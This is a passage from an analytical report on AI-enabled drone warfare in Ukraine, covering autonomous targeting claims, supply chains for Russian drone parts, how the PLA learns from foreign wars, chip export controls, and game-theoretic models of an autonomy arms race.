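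Other software passes sightings to the units that can act on them. Dominican Republic Post's *Attacks will be fully autonomous* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera, describes Ukraine's DELTA and Russia's Svod, which put the positions of both armies on a live map and can alert the nearest artillery unit. Russia has been issuing Svod to front-line units since trials in late 2025. Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London, thinks this network matters more than the AI on any one drone. Both armies say the software offers options and a commander chooses, but Miron says it is impossible to find out how far that is true.

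Coordinated groups of drones have been rarer. The Cipher Brief, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times by late 2025, with three to eight drones each time. That is roughly 300 to 800 flights, in a war where the two armies launch thousands of drones a day. Samuel Bendett, an adviser to CNA, thinks the parts of a true swarm exist but nobody has yet put them together. He doubts that a group could adapt if its target moved or the battlefield changed.

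Most Russian attacks reported as swarms have consisted of many drones sent at a single target without communicating with one another, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Ukraine's Spider Web operation of June 2025, which used more than 100 FPV drones against Russian air bases, relied heavily on people to direct it.

The V2U, the Russian drone that can reportedly choose its own targets, is harder to judge. Ukrainian military intelligence published a description of it in June 2025, based on wreckage. Wreckage can show what computer a drone carried and what its software could do, but not how often V2Us picked a target without help or how often they picked the wrong one.

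### Weapons that choose their own targets

More than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* said that no weapon yet combined navigation, detection, target selection and attack without a pilot, though each ability was in use separately. One developer thought both sides could already combine them but seldom did. Reportedly, there were still no weapons by the end of 2025 that could identify, rank and pursue several kinds of target without human action.

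In June 2026, a claim emerged that Ukraine had used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for targets and killed soldiers in a "Terminator mode". Kyiv has not confirmed his account.

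The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reports that the drones were set to destroy anything in a given area, so even if the claim is true, it may show less than the title suggests. A weapon set this way does not have to tell a soldier from a farmer, any more than a landmine does. If the test had gone very well, we would probably also have heard of more attacks like it.

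The evidence for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026 is much stronger. A small Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and killed a university student and two men. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), investigators think no pilot was involved. The drone had a camera but no antenna, and it flew in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. Its Nvidia computer, a model that costs a few hundred dollars, held images of the terrain and code that showed what kinds of target the drone could recognise. These findings come from officials in Ukraine, which is a party to the war, but New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model.

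Operators had sent the drone to that petrol station, and the software probably chose to aim at the propane tanks there. Whether this makes the drone an autonomous weapon depends on what counts as the target. If the target was a propane tank, the drone selected it. If it was the petrol station, people selected it and the software only chose where to strike, which is closer to terminal guidance. In either case, nobody could have called off the attack once the drone was on its way. The drone missed the tanks and killed people whom the software had not chosen and may never have detected.

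Ukrainian officials say Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. The group of six was probably not a swarm, since drones that transmit nothing have few ways to coordinate. In September, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield but plausibly could within a few years. Forecasts in this field have often been too early. Still, the software in the Zaporizhzhia drone ran on a cheap computer in a cheap airframe, so cost is unlikely to be holding Russia back. Better explanations seem to be that the software is not accurate enough and that piloted drones are often adequate.

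### Ukraine's policy and its data

Ukraine's defence ministry says that a person makes every decision to use a weapon. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reports that Ukraine bans its drones from targeting people fully autonomously in the final stage of an attack, and that officials have discussed loosening the rules with defence companies. Small Wars Journal describes a broader ban on AI in that stage, which seems inconsistent with the ministry's own trials of terminal guidance.

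A ban on targeting people still allows drones to hunt trucks, although trucks usually have drivers. Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until the summer of 2026, told The New York Times that Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. Ukraine's policy therefore describes how its forces say they fight now, but has not stopped them from preparing to fight differently.

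In March 2026, Ukraine opened battlefield data for training AI models. Models that recognize vehicles need aerial images of them in many conditions, such as half hidden by trees, covered in mud or under a welded cage. Military exercises could not produce this much variety. Foreign developers get data they could not collect themselves, and Ukraine may get better software in return.

Drone footage from the war has gaps that collecting more would not fill. Jamming often cut the video before impact, so footage may be scarcest for the last seconds of an attack, when terminal guidance has to work. The recordings also show what pilots attacked, but seldom why they left something else alone. A model trained on them could become very good at finding vehicles without learning when to hold fire. The recordings go out of date as vehicle crews change their camouflage and armour, which gives an advantage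 to whoever can keep collecting new footage.

### Russia's approach

Soviet officers wrote in the 1980s about "reconnaissance-strike complexes", which would connect sensors directly to long-range weapons. Svod is a cheaper version of that idea, with small drones supplying much of the information. Russia has combined this with very large numbers of drones. President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that the country had produced 1.5 million drones in the past year and needed many more, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*.

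Russia has also reorganised its forces. In December 2024, it announced a separate branch for uncrewed systems. Its Rubikon centre, founded earlier that year, sends specialist crews to important parts of the front, where they hunt Ukrainian drone pilots and supply vehicles. Raska treats new formations of this kind as one sign that a military is putting a concept into practice.

In AI, Russia has concentrated on narrow tools. Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI would rule the world, but Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, notes that Russia lags in the most advanced models. Dubow blames Russia's foreign policy, which isolated its researchers and drove many technology workers abroad. But developers don't need a leading laboratory to build a small model that recognises propane tanks. Russian developers can also use foreign AI. Poda (2026), in *How AI is fighting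 in the war in Ukraine*, describes a report by Anthropic on Russian operators who had handed espionage and weapons work to AI agents. A country can therefore be far behind in foundational AI and still be among the first to use AI in a new weapon.

### Attack or defence?

In the ground war, cheap drones have mostly helped defenders, because attacking soldiers have to cross open country in view of drone cameras while defenders can wait in cellars. Arab News describes movement within 30 kilometres of the front as extremely dangerous, and both sides leave "sleeping" drones on the ground for hours until a target passes. Russia took less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory in 2025, despite its larger army.

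Drones are not the only reason for this. Ukraine's offensive in the summer of 2023 failed against minefields, artillery and attack helicopters, when there were far fewer FPV drones than there are now. Drones can also help an attacker who gains control of the air at low altitude. In March 2025, Russian drone crews made the main supply road into Ukraine's foothold in Russia's Kursk region so dangerous that Ukrainian troops there could not get enough ammunition, and they gave up most of the ground. It may be more accurate to say that drones make movement dangerous, which usually hurts the attacker but can also hurt defenders, who have to move supplies.

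Long-range drones have favoured the attacker. Spider Web destroyed bombers thousands of kilometres from the front, and Russia sends waves of Shahed drones at Ukrainian cities almost every night. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, told NATO officers in 2025 that no member country he knew of could defend its cities against 200 to 300 Shaheds a day.

Autonomy may now be helping the defence to catch up. InternetUA's *В Україні випробували дрон, який збиває "Шахеди" майже без участі людини* (2026) describes an interceptor that shot down a Shahed in the Kharkiv region. The operator picks a target on a screen and clicks once. The interceptor then launches, flies towards the Shahed, recognises it and steers into it. Fedorov said that the system automates 95 per cent of the process, which does not mean that it hits 95 per cent of Shaheds. According to Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine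 Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds*, Ukraine is producing more such interceptors.

Interceptor drones typically cost a few thousand dollars, less than the Shaheds they destroy, whereas American destroyers in the Red Sea fired missiles that cost far more than the drones they shot down. The software's task is also easier than in ground attacks, because a Shahed has a distinctive shape, flies against a mostly empty sky and carries no civilians. Autonomy therefore seems likely to become reliable in air defence before it does in attacks on ground targets.

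Joey Gagnard, a former US Army chief warrant officer, expects the opposite, that large swarms would give the aggressor a decisive advantage. Nobody has used a large swarm in the war, so his prediction can't be tested against it.

### How far the lessons carry

The University of Glasgow's *Is Ukraine the future of war?* argues that Ukraine took up drones because it was short of artillery shells and young recruits, and a £200 consumer drone with a grenade could partly make up for both. On this view, a rich country should be slow to copy Ukraine. But Russia had far more shells and still built drones by the million, so scarcity cannot be the whole explanation. The argument against rushing to copy Ukraine is stronger for the United States and China, whose aircraft and long-range missiles can do much that neither side in Ukraine has been able to do.

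Distance also limits how far the lessons apply elsewhere. A fibre-optic drone with a range of 30 kilometres is very useful in the Donbas but would be of little use in the middle of the Taiwan Strait. In a war over Taiwan, most of what Ukraine has shown about small drones would apply to fighting on the beaches and inland. The war in Ukraine has shown little about robotic fighter aircraft, because neither side has used them in large numbers and both sides' air defences have kept most crewed aircraft away from enemy lines.

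The evidence from the sea is more encouraging for Taiwan. Ukraine had almost no navy left in 2022, yet it used missiles and drone boats to sink several Russian warships and push the rest of the fleet out of the western Black Sea. In May 2025, one of its Magura V7 boats shot down two Russian Su-30 fighters. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) reports that Ukraine's naval drones now help enforce a blockade. Although these boats are attack weapons, Ukraine has used them to try to keep an enemy fleet away from its coast, which Taiwan would also be trying to do.

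However, people steered the Magura boats, usually over satellite links that Russia could not reliably cut. The Black Sea campaign is therefore mainly evidence that cheap remote-controlled weapons are effective. China would try much harder to cut such links in a war over Taiwan, and if it succeeded, Taiwan's boats would need far more autonomy than Ukraine's have needed. China would also bring a larger fleet, better prepared for drone boats because its officers have watched this war. Russia could not even replace its losses with ships from its other fleets, because Turkey had closed the straits to them.

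Time may be the largest difference between the war in Ukraine and a war over Taiwan. Ukraine and Russia had years to answer each jammer with new software and each new drone with a new defence, and the first versions often worked badly. If the United States had only a week to ten days to defeat an invasion of Taiwan, as Ochmanek says, each side would fight mostly with the software it had on the first day.

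## How do these concepts spread, and what slows them?

Iran designed the Shahed attack drone, Russia builds it by the thousand, and the United States has copied it. According to Steckler's Carnegie Endowment study, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), an American company with perhaps fifteen employees won a $30 million contract for the copy in summer 2025. US forces were flying it in combat less than a year later.

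Copying a way of fighting takes longer than acquiring the technology for it. An army can buy or capture the machines, and their software costs almost nothing to copy, but soldiers and commanders have to practise using both.

### Drones, chips and software

Much of the hardware is civilian. Chinese companies have over 80 per cent of the global drone market, according to Carnegie Endowment figures, and a motor or battery made for a camera drone can also power a small attack drone. Many of the onboard computers come from American companies. Russia gets Nvidia's Jetson processors, small computers suited to robots and drones, through resellers outside Nvidia's approved channels.

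Software spreads even more easily because developers publish so much of it. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that Russian developers adapt language models that anyone can download, such as the Western Llama and Mistral and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek, instead of trying to build leading models from scratch. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, as Horowitz pointed out in 2018, so a country can use a model that it could not have trained itself.

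Drone guidance is cheap too. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law provides its modules for $300 per drone. Engineers still have to adapt the software to each type of drone, which Steckler says takes hours in Ukraine, where some drones come from factories and others from workshops with a 3D printer.

### Where Russia's drone parts come from

The most repeated figure about this trade is that China supplies 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) takes it from a June 2025 CEPA article, which attributes it only to Ukraine. The figure seems to come from Oleh Ivashchenko, the head of Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, who said that 80 per cent of these electronics were of Chinese origin at the beginning of 2025 (Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, *China supplies special chemicals, gunpowder and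 machine tools*, 2025).

Three months earlier, Estonia's foreign intelligence service had found that about 80 per cent of critical components reached Russia's drone programme through China, according to DroneXL's *Russian drones run on smuggled tech* (2025), but it was describing Western technology. UNITED24 Media's *Beijing is powering Russia's drone war* quotes a NATO official as saying that about 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones "and other modern equipment" are Chinese-made. This is the broadest of the three claims, and it may just repeat the Ukrainian one.

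Two counts of actual parts give lower figures. Ukraine's military intelligence found that 60 to 65 per cent of the electronics in one Geran-2, the Russian version of the Shahed, came from China, as Romanenko (2025) reports in *Share of Chinese electronics in Shahed drones grows to 65%*. Of 705 parts that help Russian drones run AI, CSIS attributed less than 9 per cent to China. American companies accounted for 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory.

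These figures differ partly because CSIS counted only AI-related parts and sorted them by where their maker has its headquarters. If an American processor reached Russia through a reseller in Shenzhen, CSIS would count it as American, while Estonia would count it as part of the flow from China. China probably supplies most of the ordinary electronics, while the processors that let a drone recognise a target are still mainly American designs.

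China can also choose which buyers to cut off. RUSI (2025) reports that it withheld batteries from the American drone maker Skydio in December 2024 and steered production towards Russia and away from Ukraine. *Authoritarian Learning*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, puts China's 2023 drone exports at about $14.5 million to Russia and barely $200,000 to Ukraine. The second figure must leave out most of the drones Ukraine received, which presumably came through other countries. Ukraine was once the largest buyer of Mavic camera drones, and at around $2,000 each, $200,000 buys only 100 of them.

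### What China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange

Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general whom CEPA quotes, says Russia has formed a "learning community" with China, Iran and North Korea. Iran contributed the Shahed design, China sells parts and machine tools, North Korea offers labour, and Russia has combat experience to share.

All four contributions come together at Alabuga, an industrial zone in the Russian region of Tatarstan that builds Shahed-type drones. Euromaidan Press' *Moscow boasts of domestic drone production* reports that Chinese components keep the region's drone plants running. Kempkey and colleagues write that North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers there, a figure from a December 2025 article in 38 North, a publication about North Korea. That figure is the agreement's upper limit and does not show how many workers have arrived. Workers who go would learn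 to mass-produce attack drones, and North Korea may value that more than their wages.

Chinese and Russian soldiers have also exchanged skills. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, June 26, 2026* cites Reuters reports that the PLA trained about 200 Russian personnel, mainly in mine clearing and drone operations. In June 2026, the EU's foreign policy chief said the EU had verified reports of such training, and China called the statement a "smear". Kirichenko's *The US Must Beware the Deepening China-Russia Axis* cites leaked documents as showing that Russia is helping China prepare for a possible invasion of Taiwan.

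The evidence is much stronger for parts than for shared AI. Much of it also comes from Ukrainian and Western officials, who have reasons to present the four countries as a single threat. The four countries also have different interests. Estonia's intelligence chief thinks China mainly wants to prevent a Russian defeat because a defeat would be a victory for the United States, and China could pursue that goal without sharing its best military software.

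### Armed groups

Iran has given attack drones to the Houthis in Yemen and to Hezbollah in Lebanon. Kempkey and colleagues write that lessons from Russia's use of Shaheds went into the weapons these groups later received. They cite an article from November 2022, about two months after Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukraine, so it can't cover much of how those lessons were passed on.

Mexican cartels carried out five drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023, according to figures that Kempkey and colleagues take from the CSIS researcher Henry Ziemer. Ukrainian investigators have looked into reports that people with cartel links joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly FPV drones. But the cartels cannot have started using drones this way, because their attacks had already multiplied before Russia's full-scale invasion.

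Kempkey and colleagues conclude that armed groups have so far gained human skill rather than AI from these wars. That may change, because software is easier to spread than skill. A pilot needs months of practice to hit a moving vehicle, but terminal guidance software does the hardest part and can be copied like any other file.

### How the PLA learns from other people's wars

The PLA has little recent combat experience, so it depends heavily on studying other countries' wars. *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026* (Kumar, 2026) describes how Beijing learned from the Gulf War of 1990–91 that its copied Soviet weapons were obsolete. The Iraq War, which began in 2003, then pushed the PLA towards making its army, navy and air force fight together. The joint commands this required came only with the reforms of 2015 and 2016, about twelve years after television coverage had shown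 how American forces fought in Iraq.

These concepts spread partly because the United States publishes much of its military thinking. The Chinese article on drone attacks against a destroyer, for example, used simulations from the US Naval Postgraduate School. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) finds that PLA commentators often cite American operations as examples of effective uncrewed combat, and that several large Chinese drones resemble the American MQ-9 Reaper.

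ISW argues that the PLA is learning selectively from Ukraine. In March 2026, *PLA Daily* praised Russia's Rubikon centre for how its front-line units and developers learn from each other, but left out the centre's use of cheap drones. Two weeks later, the newspaper argued that AI-driven swarms would be the next stage of uncrewed warfare, although neither side in Ukraine has made much use of them. The PLA was interested in swarms long before that war, and a researcher with PLA links applied for a patent on the technology in 2009. Wuthnow's *Rightsizing Chinese Military Lessons from Ukraine* similarly finds that many of the lessons confirm ideas the PLA had been considering for years.

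Some Chinese writing doesn't fit this picture. Another *PLA Daily* article that March argued for cheap mass-produced drones. Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) describes researchers who studied how Iran used inexpensive drones to exhaust much costlier interceptors. ISW also accepts that the PLA's approach may prove better. The PLA's purchases and training will be better evidence of its thinking than its newspaper. If the PLA changed its mind, ISW would expect it to train FPV pilots in large numbers and put drone companies into ordinary brigades.

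Reading also cannot replace practice. According to the Carnegie Endowment study, Ukrainian soldiers say an FPV pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective. CSIS largely credits private drone schools for the rapid spread of new drones in Russia, because the schools keep changing their courses and put pilots in touch with engineers. The PLA can read about these schools, but it would need its own, with instructors who have recent front-line experience.

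### Aircraft carriers and cheap drones

A military can understand an innovation and still be unable to use it. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, which *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* applies to AI, explains this by the money and organisational change that adoption requires. The money needed depends on unit cost and on whether civilian industry already makes the technology. The organisational change is greatest if the innovation alters what a force sees as its main job or threatens its highest-status members, such as fighter pilots.

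Expensive innovations that require little organisational change favour rich, established powers, but cheap ones that require a lot of change can hurt those powers, because a newer force has fewer habits and careers to give up. In the mid-nineteenth century, every European country had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. Prussia was the first to work out how to use them together to move and direct large armies quickly, and the others had to reorganise to catch up.

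Aircraft carriers cost a great deal, and their crews have to launch and recover aircraft at sea while coordinating with the rest of the fleet. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. China's navy had worked on it for two decades by 2018, when Horowitz judged that it was only starting to become competent. A small attack drone costs a few hundred dollars, and a platoon can start using one without senior commanders having to change how the force operates.

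AI-based concepts seem to divide between these two patterns. Terminal guidance spreads like the cheap drone because it is a small addition to a weapon soldiers already use. A force of robotic fighters or a large swarm seems to spread more like the carrier. It requires new units, new ways of sharing the airspace and commanders who trust the software, and pilots would lose some of their status. Steckler expects a similar division within the US military, with plenty of cheap drones under human control and far fewer large autonomous ones.

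Horowitz thought software for managing a whole battle might spread slowly because it had no obvious civilian counterpart. Maven is partial evidence against this, because a private company built it and it uses a commercial language model. A country with enough money could probably buy a similar system, but it would still need sensors to supply the data and officers who knew when to distrust the results.

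An organisation can waste technology it already has, as the US Army did with drones. In Iraq in 2006, one brigade flew drones alongside Apache attack helicopters, and its commander said this raised the missions' success rate from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. From 2014, the Army gave helicopter units a drone called the Shadow, mainly to find targets for the Apaches. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that an Apache could handle. Some units therefore left their Shadows behind when they went to war, but the Army kept the programme until 2025.

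Steckler served in a squadron that the Army named its best aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to this pairing. The Army had made much the same mistake as the Royal Navy, which used its first carriers to find targets for battleships.

### Can controls on chips and models slow the spread?

The United States has tried to slow China's military use of AI mainly by restricting chip exports, and has repeatedly tightened and loosened the rules. In October 2022, it limited exports of the most powerful chips. A January 2025 framework would have extended the controls to the trained weights of advanced models, the files needed to run them. Within four months, the government announced that it would withdraw the framework. In December 2025, it approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful data-centre chip, to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

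Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that such controls rest on the false assumption that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into it. They say the exchange ratio is what matters in war, meaning how much one side spends to destroy something compared with what the other side loses. Ukraine's forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on processors with roughly a fourteenth of the power of an H200. Gupta and Reddie also point to Zhousidun, a Chinese set of images for training software to recognise the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers, which a small model can also do.

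Suppose an unguided drone costs $500 and hits its target 15 per cent of the time, so each hit costs about $3,300. Adding a $300 guidance module that raised the hit rate to 75 per cent would cut the cost per hit to about $1,070. No limit on large AI models would prevent this improvement. The saving depends on the hit rates, though. If the unguided drone already hit 40 per cent of the time, each hit would cost $1,250, and the module would save little money, though it would still save pilots' time. In all these cases, a hit would cost far less than an armoured vehicle.

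The case for controls is much stronger for AI used in headquarters. Steckler cites an official at the US agency that analyses satellite images, who said machine vision raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude to Maven raised it to 5,000. The Iran war showed that faster processing does not mean better targets, but a rival without such a model would be slower at work both sides consider vital. Running a model for thousands of staff also takes data centres full of chips. Ukraine's computing systems are already under strain as it uses more AI for targeting and coordination.

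Both sides of this argument can cite DeepSeek. Gupta and Reddie use it as evidence that Chinese companies can train excellent models on chips that the rules allow. Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI* points out that the company also had Nvidia A100s, which it bought before the United States restricted them. A later Chinese company without such a stockpile might not be able to train a comparable model. DeepSeek's famous $6 million training cost also left out the chips, data centres and researchers' salaries.

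Once a company has published a model, chip controls cannot stop the PLA from downloading it. They can only limit how many copies the PLA can run and delay the next model. A delay could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan if it lasted a year or two and large models were improving quickly. It would matter much less if last year's model were good enough to sort intelligence reports.

Gupta and Reddie want the government to test what AI systems can do, including small ones, and to set its export limits accordingly, though they do not claim that computing power is irrelevant. Such tests would probably find dangerous systems that the current limits miss, but that would not make those systems controllable. If a cheap processor is enough to guide a drone, export officials have no practical way to keep it from a determined buyer. Russia, for example, has obtained Jetsons despite heavy sanctions.

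### Eight barriers, and which of them bind China

Steckler identifies eight barriers that slow the US military, using autonomous drones as the test case. For example, Replicator, a Pentagon programme that began in 2023, promised several thousand cheap autonomous weapons within two years but had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. The table gives an American example of each barrier, taken from the Carnegie Endowment study, and a rough judgement about China.

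| Barrier | American example | Does it bind China? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best recognition models that fit on small devices do about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions | Yes |
| Culture | Army aviators treated drones as helpers for helicopters | Yes, partly for different reasons |
| Bureaucracy | Replicator had to use the armed services' existing contracts | Probably, but the evidence is thin |
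| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Much less |
| Industry | Drone makers depend on Chinese batteries, magnets and basic chips | Hardly at all for drones, but yes for advanced chips |
| Testing | An uncrewed Navy helicopter needed six years between its first flight and clearance for operations | Yes, unless the PLA accepts more failures |
| Integration | A warship's captain put off an AI update during the 2024 fighting with the Houthis, unsure about using it in combat | Yes |
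| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire | Unclear |

The United States and China differ most in industry. One drone manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", because weapons there cannot use Chinese components. China's leaders also do not have to persuade a legislature to scrap an old aircraft, and they do not face protests like those by Google's employees, after which the company gave up its Project Maven contract in 2018.

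Culture may slow the PLA more than it slows the American military. According to ISW, China's leader, Xi Jinping, has purged more than 100 senior officials since 2022, and the commission that runs the armed forces has shrunk from seven members to two, one of them Xi. About 60 per cent of the purged officials were on the operational side, which would have to develop new ways of fighting. A Chinese officer who reports that a favoured swarm does not work risks prison. American officers also kept reporting success with the Shadow, though they would have risked only a promotion by reporting failure.

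Specialists disagree about how much this matters. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk, 2026) describes a range of opinion, including the view that the PLA cannot overcome its cultural and organisational problems. ISW, however, advises Taiwan and the United States to assume that they will face an effective force.

The Chinese Communist Party's insistence on controlling its army could slow or speed up China's adoption of autonomous weapons. The party might refuse to let weapons choose their own targets. But Horowitz suggests that autocratic governments, which do not trust their people, may like handing some decisions to algorithms. After purging many generals, Xi might trust software more than their replacements.

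Steckler wants to keep some barriers, including testing. The Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 per cent in May 2025. Steckler considers this a mistake because soldiers stop using equipment that fails, and some may die before they stop. The American B-29 bomber of the Second World War went into production before testing had finished, and engine trouble destroyed more B-29s than enemy fire did.

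War would remove some of the barriers. Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed weapon, and can now do it in as little as two weeks. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," one soldier told Steckler. That works for a cheap drone, but a ship's crew cannot stop using its missile defences during an attack.

Steckler expects that in a war with China, American political obstacles would disappear first, bureaucratic ones soon afterwards, and cultural ones after some early losses. The shortage of parts would remain, since the United States now gets batteries, magnets and basic chips from China and could not quickly replace that supply. China would have the factories, but its officers would be testing their ideas in combat for the first time in their careers.

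## How does an arms race form around a new concept, and is there one now?

In an arms race, rivals expand or improve their forces faster than usual, each in response to the other. Governments often speed up a weapons programme because they think a rival is speeding up its own, and the rival may be doing so for the same reason. Two armies that buy a lot of drones are not in an arms race if each would have bought them whatever the other did.

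The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War grew around a new kind of battleship. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster than any other battleship and carried more than twice as many heavy guns as most. It made older battleships obsolete, and Britain had the most of them. Germany was now only a little behind instead of far behind, so it had more reason to compete. Chinese planners may have seen a similar opening in 2021, when the PLA identified swarms as a field in which it might overtake the United States.

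### The security dilemma

A state can start an arms race without wanting one. Suppose the United States puts 1,000 strike drones on Okinawa to stop a Chinese landing on Taiwan. The drones could also attack ships in Chinese ports, and Chinese planners cannot be sure they won't. China therefore buys more air defences and some long-range drones. Those drones can reach Okinawa, so the United States has to spend more to protect its forces there. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, so the rival responds.

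Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is mildest when defence is easier than attack and defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. If a state builds fortresses, for example, its neighbours can see that these cannot be used to invade them. It is much harder to tell whether weapons that depend on software are defensive.

One reason an arms race can form is that outsiders can count fighters on a runway from satellite images but cannot see how good the software is. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that there may be no way to find out whose swarming algorithm is better except by fighting. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, adds that states can easily conceal or falsify software and training data.

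Rivals can still see much of what surrounds the software, such as launch trucks, exercises and new units. Much of what Americans know about Chinese swarms comes from Chinese journals. Rivals have more trouble telling whether the drones work well and whether a person still approves each attack. Anduril's Altius drone, for example, can attack with or without that approval, and would look the same from outside either way.

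A software update could also reach thousands of drones in a day, whereas a navy needs years to build a warship and its rivals can watch the work. At a Pentagon budget briefing in April 2026, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney said that drones and the defences against them now evolve "in a timeframe of weeks". A rival's planners therefore have to prepare for what the drones might do after the next update. They may well overestimate the drones' new abilities, because a military that installs software overnight still needs time to find out whether it works. The captain who put off an AI update during the fighting with the Houthis understood this, but an enemy watching the ship could not have known about the delay.

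Much of the software is equally useful for attack and defence. A program that recognises landing ships can help protect a coast, but it can also help a blockading fleet find merchant ships. The hardware sometimes indicates which use is intended. Ukraine's interceptor drones are fairly clearly defensive, and a drone with a range of 50 kilometres cannot reach China from Taiwan. The long-range drones that the United States would need in the Pacific would not reassure China in the same way.

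Civilian production makes it even harder to compare American and Chinese military drone production. Ferguson compares a Pentagon plan to make 300,000 military drones by 2027 with expected Chinese output of 8 to 15 million drones in 2026. Most of the Chinese drones must be for civilian customers, so the figure does not measure China's arsenal. But the factories could switch to attack drones in a war, and American planners would be unwise to ignore them.

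### Automating or holding back

A simple game shows how two states can end up in a race that neither wants. Each state either automates, letting its weapons choose their own targets, or holds back and leaves that choice to people. The table shows how good each outcome is for the state making the decision, and it applies equally to both states.

| | The rival holds back | The rival automates |
|---|---|---|
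| **Hold back** | 3 | 1 |
| **Automate** | 4 or 2.5 | 2 |

If a state gets 4 by automating alone, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When the rival holds back, a state gets 4 by automating and 3 by holding back. When the rival automates, it gets 2 by automating and 1 by holding back. Automating is better in both cases, so both states automate and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 if both had held back.

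If automating alone pays only 2.5, neither state gains by exploiting a rival that holds back. The only reason to automate is the fear that the rival will. Write p for the probability that the rival holds back. On average:

- holding back is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p
- automating is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

The expected payoffs from holding back and automating are equal when p, the chance that the rival holds back, is two-thirds. If a state thinks its rival is 80 per cent likely to hold back, it can expect 2.6 from doing the same and 2.4 from automating, so it should hold back. If it puts the chance at 50 per cent, it can expect 2 from holding back and 2.25 from automating, so it should automate. Two states that would both prefer restraint may therefore automate because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back.

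Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth, because nobody has measured how much a great power would gain if it automated and its rivals did not. A short lead makes that gain smaller. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Scharre thinks a lead of up to a year makes no difference to a military that is five or perhaps ten years behind the leading companies in adopting AI.

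But slow adoption also makes falling behind more damaging. A state that held back might copy its rival's software quickly but would still need years to train the units that use it. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary whom Scharre quotes, has asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make worse decisions, but faster.

Each state also has to guess how its rival sees the game. Suppose Chinese leaders value automating alone at 2.5 but believe American leaders value it at 4. The Chinese leaders will expect the United States to automate whatever China does, so they should automate too. American leaders may be reasoning the same way about China.

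Real rivals face this choice repeatedly, which can make restraint possible even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state threatens to automate permanently if it catches the other automating. If both hold back, each gets 30 points over ten years. A state that automates in secret gets 4 points a year until its rival notices and 2 a year after that. Its total is 22 points if the rival notices after one year and 36 if the rival takes eight. Cheating beats holding back only if it stays hidden for more than five of the ten years. A state could not hide a new fleet of battleships for that long, but it might be able to hide a software change in drones it already has.

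The game is much simpler than the real choice. States can automate some weapons and not others, and navies have let shipboard guns fire automatically at incoming missiles for decades without starting an arms race. The game's numbers are also invented, though the conclusion that restraint depends on trust holds for many other numbers.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist who had driven an ambulance in the First World War, wanted to know why some arms races level off and others do not. Write x and y for two rivals' military spending. Richardson's equations are:

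- yearly change in x = k × y − a × x + g
- yearly change in y = l × x − b × y + h

The reaction rates, k and l, measure how strongly each state responds to its rival's spending. The fatigue rates, a and b, measure how strongly each state's own spending limits further increases, for example because taxpayers object. The constants, g and h, represent a steady pressure to arm, regardless of what the rival spends. Richardson had old grievances in mind, but an ambitious arms industry would have the same effect.

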